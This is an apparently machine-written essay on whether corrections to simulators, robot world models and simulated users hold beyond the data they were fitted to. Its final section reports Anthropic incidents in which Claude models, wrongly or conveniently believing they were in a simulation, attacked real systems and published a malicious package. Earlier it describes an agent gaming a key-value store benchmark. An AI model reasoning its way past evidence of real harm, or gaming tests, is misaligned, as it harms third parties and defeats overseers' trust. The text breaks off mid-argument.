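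Developers can often reduce the harm from being wrong. If a tested backup reduces the loss from 100,000 to 10, the same trial is worthwhile unless the chance of destruction exceeds 98 per cent. Where no backup is possible, or where the harm would fall on other people, a pessimistic floor or a rule to ask a person first is better, even though it leaves the agent's belief untested.

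## Whether a correction holds outside the data it was fitted to

The five views part first over extrapolation. Anyone can check a correction where there are observations, but an agent that learns or takes on a new task soon acts where there are none. O'Hagan's example of an object that warms up and then cools shows how little a good fit can guarantee. The object's real temperature at time t and the simulator's prediction are

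ζ(t) = 10t / (1 + t²/10)^1.5

η(t,θ) = θ₁ t exp(−θ₂t)

where θ₁ is the initial heating rate and θ₂ controls the cooling. No values of θ₁ and θ₂ make the two curves the same. O'Hagan fitted both parameters to 91 observations from each of three time ranges, without a discrepancy term. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data used | Time of peak |
|---|---|
| Times 0.1 to 1 | 5.00 (0.47) |
| Times 0.2 to 2 | 3.61 (0.13) |
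| Times 0.4 to 4 | 2.52 (0.04) |
| True value | 2.24 |

The peak time estimated from the earliest data is more than twice the true value and almost six standard errors from it. The widest range of data includes the peak, so estimating its time no longer requires extrapolation, and the error falls to 0.28. But the standard error falls by a larger factor, so the true time is seven standard errors from the estimate.

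With its parameters fitted to times 0.1 to 1, the simulator stays within 0.1 of the real temperature throughout that range, so the early data don't reveal the problem. At time 4 it predicts 19.0, but the real temperature is 9.5. A correction estimated from the early residuals would be based on errors of less than 0.1, but the correction needed at time 4 is −9.5. A Gaussian process correction would in any case shrink to zero away from the data. For the simple machine, O'Hagan found that more readings at efforts up to 4 did not improve the corrected prediction at an effort of 6. O'Hagan argues that extrapolation requires good prior knowledge of the discrepancy outside the range of the data, which is "seriously challenging" to get.

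Using the true parameters improves the extrapolation here. O'Hagan defines them from the real curve as 10 and 0.413. With those values the simulator is 2.1 too low at time 1, far worse than the fitted version, but only 1.9 too low at time 4. On the simple machine, however, the fitted slope predicted the work at an effort of 6 better than the true slope did. So neither the true parameters nor the best-fitting ones are a safe general choice for extrapolation. The better choice depends on the shape of what the simulator leaves out in the unmeasured region.

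### Why a better policy leaves the data behind

An AI system can have this problem even in an environment that never changes. Suppose a robot arm's world model learned from recordings in which the arm always grasped cups from the side. A new policy that grasps them from above takes the arm into states that the recordings hardly cover. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *World-Gymnast* that errors may compound when a policy's observations stray too far from the world model's training data.

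A video world model usually learns to predict the next frames from real ones, but in a long prediction it has to continue from frames it generated itself, so small flaws in one clip corrupt the next. Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Robot World Models*, show a bowl dissolving into a blob within seconds. They argue that more training on real frames cannot fix this, because such training never includes flawed frames to continue from.

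Optimization makes the problem worse because it favors actions that the model overrates. Suppose a planner compares 100 actions, each worth 50, using a model whose errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will average about 62.5, though the action is still worth only 50. With 10,000 actions, the highest estimate will average about 69. If the actions differ in value, the planner will sometimes choose a worse one because the model overrates it. Testing the model on randomly chosen actions would not reveal this problem, since its errors on those actions average zero.

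### How small errors add up

A standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits how far a model can misjudge a policy. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let a reward k steps ahead count γᵏ times as much as one now, where γ is below 1. The value of a policy is its expected total of these discounted rewards, which cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). If the policy takes action a in state s, its real value V and its value V̂ in the model obey

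V(s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) V̂(s′)

where P and P̂ are the real and modelled probabilities of the next state s′, and the model has the rewards r right. Subtracting the first line from the second, and adding and subtracting γ Σ P V̂, gives

V̂(s) − V(s) = γ Σ (P̂ − P) V̂(s′) + γ Σ P [V̂(s′) − V(s′)]

The first term is the error from one wrong prediction. Let ε be the largest total-variation error in any state and for any action, meaning half the sum of the absolute differences between P̂ and P. Since V̂ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), the first term is at most γε/(1 − γ). The second term passes on the errors of later states. If D is the largest value error in any state, the second term is at most γD, so

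D ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γD, and therefore D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the value error is at most 9.9 out of a possible 100. A planner that picks the policy with the highest modelled value can lose up to twice that, 19.8, compared with the best policy, because the modelled value may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one.

Real errors can come close to the bound. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays upright and nothing after a fall, with a discount factor of 0.99. In its model it never falls, so the predicted value is 100. If it really falls with probability 0.001 at each step, the true value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or 91.0, which is 9 per cent lower.

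The lemma is hard to use because ε is the worst error anywhere. Engineers can measure a model's average error on recorded data, but that average covers only the states the old policy visited, so it puts no limit on the error in states that only a new policy will reach.

### Learned world models in place of robot trials

Several groups tested in 2026 whether a learned world model could replace trials on a real robot. In most of these tests, the policy chose an action based on a generated camera image, and the world model then generated the next image. If the success rates matched those on the real robot, developers could compare policies without wearing out robots or resetting objects by hand.

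Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained a model for each of four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into place, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate, and sweeping a pile of pieces into a tray. Each model trained on about 600 episodes of undirected play, which one person could record in about six hours. The researchers then ran four kinds of policy, at several stages of training, from 20 matched starting positions in the model and on the robot. These positions came from the model's training distribution, so the test did not cover unfamiliar scenes.

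Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a different procedure in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*. They recorded a robot's actions in real trials and replayed them in the world model, and people judged whether each simulated attempt succeeded. The recordings came from the general-purpose policy π₀.₅ and an improved version of it, on tasks that included stacking bowls and pouring coffee beans. The researchers first used a world model trained only on DROID, a large public collection of robot recordings, and then fine-tuned it on 50 of π₀.₅'s attempts at each task.

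Bardhan and colleagues took Ctrl-World, an earlier model trained on DROID, and trained it further on its own output. The model produced 16 alternative continuations from a history of up to nine generated clips, and training reinforced those that looked most like the real recording. They tested three policies on putting a banana in a box, putting a block in a bowl and rotating a marker, and gave credit for partial progress.

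| Study | Tasks | Trials per policy and task | Correlation with real results | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | 20 real, 20 imagined | strong on every task | slightly too high, except for T pushing |
| Jain and colleagues, before fine-tuning | 5 | 20 real, each replayed | 0.56 | too low |
| Jain and colleagues, after fine-tuning | 5 | 20 real, each replayed | 0.86 | much smaller errors |
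| Bardhan and colleagues | 3 | 5 real, 11 imagined | 0.82 | too high |

Bardhan and colleagues' generated videos were closer to the real recordings than the original Ctrl-World's in about 98 per cent of comparisons, but the correlation between simulated and real results rose only from 0.80 to 0.82. With nine combinations of policy and task, the 95 per cent interval for the higher figure is roughly 0.35 to 0.96, so the sample is too small to determine whether the better videos made the model more useful for testing policies.

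Generated video can also look good and still mispredict the outcome of a robot's attempt. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 324,000 generated clips from more than 100 teams' entries to a public competition and chained 20 to 30 at a time into complete attempts. People scored how well each one matched the outcome of the corresponding real attempt. Entries with steadier backgrounds tended to score worse, with a correlation of −0.45. A model can keep the background perfectly steady by ignoring the robot's actions and generating a still picture, which is useless for judging a policy.

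The direction of the bias is the least settled result. Ma and colleagues compared success rates on four tasks and found that models from the competition often overestimated success, while their own model was closer to reality. Wang and colleagues also report scores that are too high, as do Bardhan and colleagues. Jain and colleagues found that models without fine-tuning underestimated success. One of these models was Ctrl-World, which made tasks too easy in Bardhan and colleagues' test.

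The test procedures may explain some of the difference. A policy that sees the generated images can try again after a simulated miss. Replayed actions are fixed, so if the model places the gripper slightly wrong, the simulated grasp fails with no second attempt. The tasks and scoring also differed. Whatever the cause, a developer who subtracted the overestimate measured in one test from Ctrl-World's predictions would make them worse in the other.

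### Right order, wrong rate

Choosing between policies requires a less accurate model than predicting how often one will succeed. Suppose three policies really succeed 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the time, and a world model predicts 50, 70 and 90. Every prediction is 20 points too high, but the order is right and the correlation between predicted and real rates is exactly 1. The order stays right under any shared distortion that always gives a higher score to a policy with a higher real rate. The predicted rates can still be wrong, however, and so can a decision that depends on a threshold, such as deploying only a robot that succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time.

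Wang and colleagues rely on this when they argue that their model's optimism does little harm. If one policy is much better than another in the model, they expect it to be better on the robot too. Jain and colleagues' fine-tuned model had a rank correlation with reality of 0.87, but its typical error was still 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.36 before fine-tuning. That is accurate enough to drop a poor policy but not to promise a customer a success rate.

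A bias that differs between policies can reverse their ranking. If the model overestimates a policy with a real success rate of 50 per cent by 30 points and one with 70 per cent by only 5, it rates the worse policy at 80 per cent and the better one at 75. Optimization tends to produce this kind of bias, because a policy trained to score well in the model may get part of its score from the model's mistakes, while a policy trained elsewhere does not.

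Correlations pooled over several tasks can conceal such reversals. Suppose that in reality policy A succeeds 90 per cent of the time on an easy task and 20 per cent on a hard one, while policy B succeeds 80 and 10 per cent of the time, and the model swaps the two policies' success rates on both tasks. It ranks the policies wrongly on each task, but the correlation over the four results is 0.96 because it correctly predicts much higher success rates on the easy task. Jain and colleagues compared only two policies, so their correlation must come largely from differences between tasks. Wang and colleagues plotted each task separately with many policies, which is better evidence of whether a model ranks policies correctly.

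Another measure looks at the pairs of policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. It takes the largest real performance difference among each policy's misordered pairs and averages these over all policies. Bardhan and colleagues' extra training cut this average from 0.053 to 0.006, and Jain and colleagues' fine-tuning cut it from 0.155 to 0.035. Because the measure counts only ranking errors, it can, like the correlation, look excellent even when every predicted rate is too high.

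### Policies trained inside the model

Training a policy in a world model tests the model more harshly than scoring a policy in it, because training searches for high scores. Sharma and colleagues started with a policy that had learned from human demonstrations and improved it by reinforcement learning in a video world model, with the language model GPT-4o judging whether each simulated attempt had succeeded. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy in SIMPLER, a conventional physics simulator. They then tested the starting policy and both trained versions on real robots in five batches of ten trials per task.

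| Task | Starting policy | Trained in SIMPLER | Trained in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Eggplant into the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Eggplant into the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

Real-world success rose from 4 to 72 per cent, which would not have happened if training had mostly exploited the model's mistakes. The world-model policy had not trained on these four tasks, whereas the SIMPLER policy had practised on digital copies of them. The advantage depended on the training method as well as the model. When Sharma and colleagues instead collected successful attempts from the same world model and had the policy imitate them, real-world success on the two eggplant tasks was only 10 and 17 per cent.

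Further training in the world model, starting from one image of each test scene, raised real success at closing the drawer from 62 to 100 per cent, but performance on other tasks generally fell. Sharma and colleagues also fine-tuned the world model on about 100 real attempts per task by their trained policy, and a policy trained in the updated model closed the drawer 95 per cent of the time. Updating the model with data from the new policy is the natural way to correct errors in newly visited states, but this result does not show that the update was needed, because training in the old model had already reached 100 per cent. Sharma and colleagues warn that policies may exploit "hallucinated physics" and call for rigorous safety checks before anyone deploys them where failures are dangerous.

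The other groups optimized less against their models. Jain and colleagues had the model compare four possible actions and the robot carry out the most promising, which raised average real success by about 15 per cent. With four candidates and errors like those in the planning example, the highest estimate is too high by only about one standard deviation. Wang and colleagues had people demonstrate tasks inside the world model by remote control and trained policies to copy them, so their method involved no search for high scores. One kind of policy scored 87.9 per cent when trained only on these demonstrations and 90.3 per cent when trained on the same number of real ones. The gap was wider for π₀.₅, which scored 73.1 and 88.8 per cent respectively.

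### What the views predict, and a test that would decide

Anyone who estimates a model's error and adds it back should expect the correction to work for a new policy only in situations like those already measured. The heating example supports this, and it also shows that the fit within the measured range doesn't indicate where the correction stops working.

Researchers who correct a simulator from inside expect the correction to hold more widely, because the same faulty part may affect many tasks. The motor correction that Fey and colleagues learned from a humanoid robot's walking also helped it to run and jump, and ASAP's ankle correction helped with a balancing movement that was not in its recordings. The river-flow correction was also made inside the simulator, but it made the next year's forecasts worse. An inside correction therefore doesn't always carry over to new conditions, but it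 seems to when it captures a mechanism that stays the same. For a neural network, the nearest equivalent is fine-tuning a world model, which changes its predictions at every step. However, Jain and colleagues report one pooled result for the policy that supplied the data and its improved version, so the result does not show separately how well the correction holds for the improved policy.

If data alone cannot separate wrong parameters from a wrong model, corrections that fit the old data equally well should give different predictions in new situations, and more of the old data will not show which is right. Those who prefer to allow for the error would expect every new policy to need its own check. SureSim's paired trials, for instance, correct the average for one policy at a time. Ctrl-World was biased in opposite directions in two laboratories, which supports that caution. If acting can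 hide an error, data from one policy's own choices will also miss the mistakes that matter to a different policy. None of the 2026 tests compared such data with an equal amount of deliberately varied data.

A direct experiment would fit corrections to the world model using some policies and test the corrected model on others chosen to be different. Researchers could take twelve policies for one task and fit the corrections to six similar ones, such as successive versions of the same policy. The other six should differ in how they grasp, how fast they move or how they were trained, and one of them should have been trained inside the uncorrected world model. Fifty real trials of each policy would give a standard error of about 7 percentage points in the success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which 2,500 real trials took 100 hours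 of human work, and at that rate these 600 trials would take 24 hours.

The researchers would finalize every correction before running the second group, then score the predicted order of the policies and the error in their predicted success rates. One correction would add the average gap between real and imagined success to the model's score. Another would fine-tune the model on the first group's recordings. The researchers would also repeat the fine-tuning with the same number of varied, undirected trials to test whether the source of the data matters. If fine-tuning reduces the error as much for the second group as for the first, the case for correcting the model from inside becomes much stronger. If the average gap changes size or sign between the groups, developers will need paired trials for each new policy.

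Researchers can do part of the test without a robot. They can fit several corrections that do equally well on the first group and compare their predictions for the second. Wide disagreement would show that the first group's data don't determine what the correction should be for the second. Researchers should report the results for the policy trained inside the model separately. If the model overestimates that policy's score by more than it overestimates the other policies' scores, the excess is an estimate of how much of the score came from the model's errors.

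## Whether simulated people and software can stand in for real ones

A roboticist correcting a simulator starts with equations for gravity and rigid bodies that already work, so the correction only has to supply what they leave out. An agent that handles refunds or edits code deals with customers and computer systems, and nobody has an equation for how an irritated customer will respond when asked for an order number a third time. Developers therefore use language models to imitate the customers, and sometimes the websites and terminals too. The views on correcting a simulator can help here only if someone can measure the imitation's errors and the correction still works with other people and systems.

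### How an imitation shapes an agent

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey these imitations, which they call text world models, in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*. Like other world models, text world models predict what will follow an action, but their predictions are text, such as a webpage, a terminal's output or a user's reply. Developers can build one by training a language model on recorded interactions, prompting an ordinary language model to simulate the environment, or having one write a program that does so. Developers use these models to train agents, test them, and let them preview the results of their actions.

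The main reason to use simulated stand-ins is that acting on the real thing can be slow or risky. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, points out that a single action in machine-learning engineering can mean training a model for days, and that an agent practising on a live account could move someone's money. Yang wants agents to train mostly inside world models, with a little real data to correct both the world model and the agent.

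An agent can learn the errors of the world model it trains in. Suppose a simulated terminal always reports that a clean-up command removed only temporary files. An agent trained there is rewarded for using the command and never sees it do harm, so it learns not to check first. Some developers also train agents directly to predict the next state, so that the agent can make the forecasts itself. This is useful if the training examples come from a real system. But in Simia, a method that Li and colleagues describe, a single language model simulates the user, agent and environment, and expands a handful of recorded runs into more than 90,000 artificial steps. An agent trained on those steps learns that model's assumptions about software.

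Wrong assumptions in a simulation don't always do harm. On OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work, agents trained in Simia's simulated environment did better than agents trained in the real one, perhaps because the simulation gave more consistent feedback.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest comparison of simulated users with people. The researchers used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent does customer service for an airline or a shop. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and gives the agent a database, tools for changing it and company rules to follow. A language model normally plays the customer. In this study, 451 people in the United States played the customers instead, in three groups that each covered all 165 tasks. The researchers also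 had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four compare behaviour: communication style, how users give information, how they express doubt and ask questions, and how they react to errors. Each of the four averages several measures, such as the share of turns with a polite word. If that share is M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

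100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0 per cent of its turns, compared with 15.3 per cent for people, giving a score of about 48. Only 1.0 per cent of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0 per cent for people, giving a score of about 7. The fifth score compares the agent's success with simulated users and with people on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares the ratings the two groups give the agent.

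The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Its score was close to theirs for reactions to errors (87.6, against 93.5) but much lower for style (45.1, against 87.4). The reaction score is less reliable than the style score because it counts emotional or accusing words in all turns, not just those after the agent's mistakes. More capable models were reliably more faithful only within the GPT series.

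Simulated customers tended to volunteer complete details and to stay friendly when things went wrong. In the air-purifier task, the human customer answered in fragments and took eight turns, while GPT-4o took three. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent. Four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour gave lower rates. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

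Some of the gap between people and simulators may arise because the people were playing a role. A paid participant can overlook a detail in the written instructions that a real customer would know, such as what they bought. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a similar study on τ-bench's shop tasks, examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. It attributed 62 per cent of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40 per cent of those with simulated users. Real customers make mistakes too, but neither study shows how many of these mistakes they would make.

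Simulated users also gave the agent better reviews. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as people did, its ratings were 1.11 points higher for the agent's human-likeness, on a three-option scale, and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the agent again, on a five-option scale. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's, by 0.15 points. Subtracting the same amount from all its ratings would therefore move the task-completion ratings further from people's.

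τ-bench's automatic reward does not replace human judgement either. It gives 1 if the final database matches the expected one and 0 otherwise. People considered 70.6 per cent of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful, and 33 per cent of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.168. This doesn't show that the reward is the one at fault. Customers cannot see the database, so they may believe that a refund went through when it did not. But τ-bench also has known faults in its tasks and rewards, and a single number cannot distinguish a finished task from a correct refusal.

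In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce the gap by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. The share of polite turns fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to people's 11 per cent. But the share of uncertain turns rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from people's 6 per cent, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### What simulated users miss and invent

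If half of real customers are curt and half are effusive, a simulator that makes everyone moderately polite may match the average without resembling any real customer. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) therefore compare whole distributions of real and simulated behavior in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*.

They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A language model had summarised each user's goal, and 24 simulators then pursued the same goals with an assistant. Another model described how the user behaved in every conversation, real or simulated, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. The researchers converted the descriptions into vectors and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. If P(c) is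 the share of real conversations in cluster c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones, one measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also measures misfit in a Berk–Nash equilibrium:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) ln( P(c) / Q(c) )

If P is the distribution of real users' behavior and Q is that of simulated users, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is large when the simulator rarely does what real users often do. Swapping P and Q gives a measure that is large when the simulator often does what real users rarely do. If half of real users are terse but only a tenth of simulated ones are, the two measures are 0.51 and 0.37 nats. The Jensen–Shannon divergence combines both kinds of error by comparing P and Q with their average, and is zero only if P and Q match.

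| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with UserLM-8b | 0.251 | 0.401 |
| gemma-4-31B-it with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.346 | 0.572 |

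UserLM-8b is a small model trained on the user messages in WildChat, so its scores may be inflated. In the last three rows, the researchers picked one of two simulators at random for each conversation. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the gap on coding by 8 per cent and on writing by less than 2 per cent, compared with Gemini alone. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to gemma-4-31B-it made the match worse. Mixing helps when each simulator produces behaviour that the other lacks, but many simulators behave alike, and averaging over several does not remove the errors they share.

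When simulating users in coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the way they ask for alternatives and reject proposed solutions. It did not reproduce their terse, businesslike messages and blunt orders, and it invented enthusiasm, thanks, greetings and farewells.

### An assistant trained with the wrong users

Neither comparison shows whether the errors matter when real people use an assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was an ordinary language model told to role-play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. Then 283 people did a writing task, such as a blog post, with two assistants side by side and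 chose the better reply at each turn, for at least five turns.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing users | Score with fine-tuned users | Wins against the untrained assistant, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Trained with role-playing users | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned users | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with role-playing simulated users gained 20 points with those users but nothing measurable with people. The one trained with fine-tuned simulated users won significantly more often than the untrained assistant, and beat the first assistant in 57.3 per cent of direct comparisons. Even the fine-tuned simulator seems too generous, since it gave the first assistant 12 points more than the untrained one, an improvement that people did not notice. These results are the best evidence that errors in simulated users change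 how an assistant performs with real people, and that developers can reduce the harm. However, they come from writing tasks with a small model, not from a product in daily use.

Suh and colleagues also note that the WildChat users they trained on were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Mehri and colleagues' simulated users talked to Qwen3.5, a newer model, which complicates their comparison. People with a better assistant would presumably complain and repeat themselves less, so part of the measured gap may be a reasonable reaction to a different assistant.

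### The assumed environment and the real one

Software is easier to imitate than people in that its code determines what it does and developers can often run a copy. Li and colleagues report that trained text world models predict the next state correctly about 99 per cent of the time in simple text games. Even at that accuracy, a run of 100 steps would have only a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors if errors were independent.

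A copy of a program does not include the environment it runs in. When developers test software, they assume an environment, including its inputs, workload, machines and outside services. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use "model gap" for the difference between that assumed environment and the real world in which the software will run. They use "requirement gap" for the separate difference between what the developers wrote down and what they want.

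One of their examples is a key-value store, a program that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. An agent had to make one faster. The benchmark filled the store with values from a predictable sequence, so the agent's version saved only the sequence's starting number and recalculated each value when asked. It handled about six times as many requests and passed every correctness test. Real clients store arbitrary values, which this version would have lost. The predictable values were a model gap. There was also a requirement gap, because nobody had written down that a store must keep what its clients give it.

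The model gap is the software counterpart of δ(x), but it cannot be corrected by adding a number, since no adjustment to the benchmark score would recover the lost data. Krentsel and colleagues argue that developers cannot prove the gap is closed for an open, changing system, because any fuller description of W is just another model. A closed system can be an exception. An 8-bit adder has only 65,536 input pairs, so M can cover all of its arithmetic, though not its heat or timing. For everything else, they recommend limiting what the software can reach, releasing it to a few users first, monitoring the assumptions in M and revising M when one fails. They apply the same distinction to the 2026 incidents in which models mistook real systems for part of a test. Their argument rests on such cases, and they do not measure how much their procedure narrows the gap.

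The survey by Li and colleagues identifies several ways in which text world models fail, besides accumulated errors and over-cooperative users:

- As with robot world models, an agent may leave the training data behind, and the invented responses then drift away from those of any real system.
- A predicted shop page may closely resemble the real one but omit the product the agent was looking for.
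- In a company's linked systems, language models often fail to predict the further changes that one change sets off.

Researchers can partly fix the first two problems. They can connect the simulated environment to a real database, which keeps its answers consistent, or reward the world model when a reference agent would take the same next action on the predicted page as on the real one. The third problem is the most worrying for an agent that can delete data, because an agent trained in such a model would have no reason to expect the damage.

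The evidence on deployment is weaker for software than for users. The closest case in the survey is WebEvolver, which updates a world model of websites between rounds of training. In tests that included live websites, its agents kept improving after agents with a fixed world model had stopped. But each round also retrained the agent on its successful attempts, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from a more accurate world model.

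### Whether a correction fits other users

Survey researchers estimate a discrepancy term for simulated people by pairing a human answer with a simulated answer for the same individual, much as SureSim pairs robot trials. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls the average difference within the pairs a rectifier. In tests on three long-running surveys, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found that rectification reduced the bias to below 5 per cent. When 1,000 human responses were available, using 60 to 80 per cent of them for the correction gave the best results.

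The correction can be relied on only for the group that supplied the human answers. Seshadri and colleagues recruited white speakers of Standard American English, Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and people in India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Everyone worked with GPT-4o as the agent, on tasks from a set of 18 in which it succeeded half the time with simulated users. The table covers people aged 18 to 34. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between success with people and with simulated users over six levels of difficulty. The last column shows how this error changed when the researchers told the simulator to be less polite.

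| Group | Success with people | Correction to the simulated 50% | Calibration error | Change with a less polite simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 49.2% | −0.8 | 13.0 | −5.0 |
| African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | −9.0 | 18.9 | −2.6 |
| India | 46.2% | −3.8 | 18.9 | −6.2 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | −6.5 | 15.6 | −4.2 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | −6.3 | 17.6 | +1.0 |

A developer who estimated the correction from the first group and applied it to the second would overestimate the second group's success by 8.2 points. Across all ages, the two dialects differed by a statistically significant 11.2 points, while the differences between countries were not significant. The first row also shows that an average can be nearly perfect despite large errors in both directions on particular tasks.

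Chance inflates the calibration errors, though. The researchers sorted tasks by difficulty using five simulated runs each, and a task that failed all five would probably succeed more often in another five, even with the same simulator. When they reran the tasks with the less polite simulator, 11 of the 18 changed level. The changes in the last column may therefore be partly noise. The comparison of success rates between groups avoids this problem because it uses only the results with people.

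Giving the simulator a local name and city had mixed effects too. Calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants but rose by 8.6 for Kenyans. The less polite simulator, which had lowered the error for the youngest group, raised it by 5.5 points among speakers of Standard American English aged 55 and over.

Developers could estimate a correction for each group and weight it by the group's share of users. They would need to know which differences between people matter and recruit enough people from each group. With forty people doing four tasks each, the standard error of the success rate is about 4 percentage points, which is as large as many of the differences in the table.

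Changing the task can matter as much as changing the population. HumanLM-opinion, another model trained to imitate people, matched the best simulators on coding in Mehri and colleagues' test, with a divergence of 0.247, but scored only 46.9 on Zhou and colleagues' index for customer service. A new agent can also invalidate a correction. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) reports that simulated users who start with identical descriptions can become different people when they talk to different agents, so a new agent may seem better only because its users became easier to please. More careful descriptions reduced the problem. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) goes further by learning a description of each user.

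Some of the error does seem to be common to everyone. Seshadri and colleagues' simulated users were polite in 39 per cent of their turns, while people in both dialect groups and all three other countries were polite in 18 to 22 per cent. Developers could therefore use the same correction for the simulator's politeness across these populations, but they could not do this for the agent's success rate, which also depends on how well the agent understands each group and on what its members leave unsaid. To correct the success rate, developers need new trials with the people who will use the agent.

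## Whether a mistaken belief can be told from a motive to hold it

An agent that has practised in simulations also has to recognise when it is no longer in one. In 2026 several of Anthropic's Claude models failed to do this and attacked real organisations' systems during security exercises. Finally, the five views disagree about whether anyone can observe such an error. Better information should change an agent's behaviour if it is simply wrong about where it is, but may change only what it says if it holds the wrong belief because that belief allows it to carry on.

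### What the models were told and what they concluded

In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional company's simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident, from January. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

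| Model | Evidence it met | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | bot protection on a sign-up page, genuine security certificates, outside machines installing its software | the internet was an elaborate simulation |
| Internal research model | genuine certificates and, much later, a real company's name | the internet was a sealed replica, until it recognised the company and stopped |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | a working website with hundreds of users | the company was real but part of the exercise |
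| Early version of Opus 4.6 | machines with no clear link to its task | the machines belonged to the exercise |

Early on, Mythos 5 came close to recognising that it was on the real internet. While planning to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, it noted that the sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that publishing there would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then decided that it was in a simulation after all. It decided this partly because it did not recognise the organisations behind the security certificates, which were genuine, and partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it thought was staged. It published the package, and when 15 outside machines installed it, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors.

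### From false belief to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic attributed the harm mainly to the models' false beliefs and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been misinformed, and security exercises often contain realistic details, so such details would not prove that a target was real. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three it then knew about, had stopped without prompting.

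By 31 August, Anthropic suspected that the models had interpreted the evidence in a way that let them keep their belief (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The company still listed as an open question whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs of reality.

In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements. The faults it now identified were biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence selectively to justify their actions, and recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task.

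### Why the act alone cannot decide

Suppose that an agent values finishing its task at b, counts the harm of attacking a real system as c, and believes with probability p that the system is real. It attacks if

b > pc, or equivalently p < b/c

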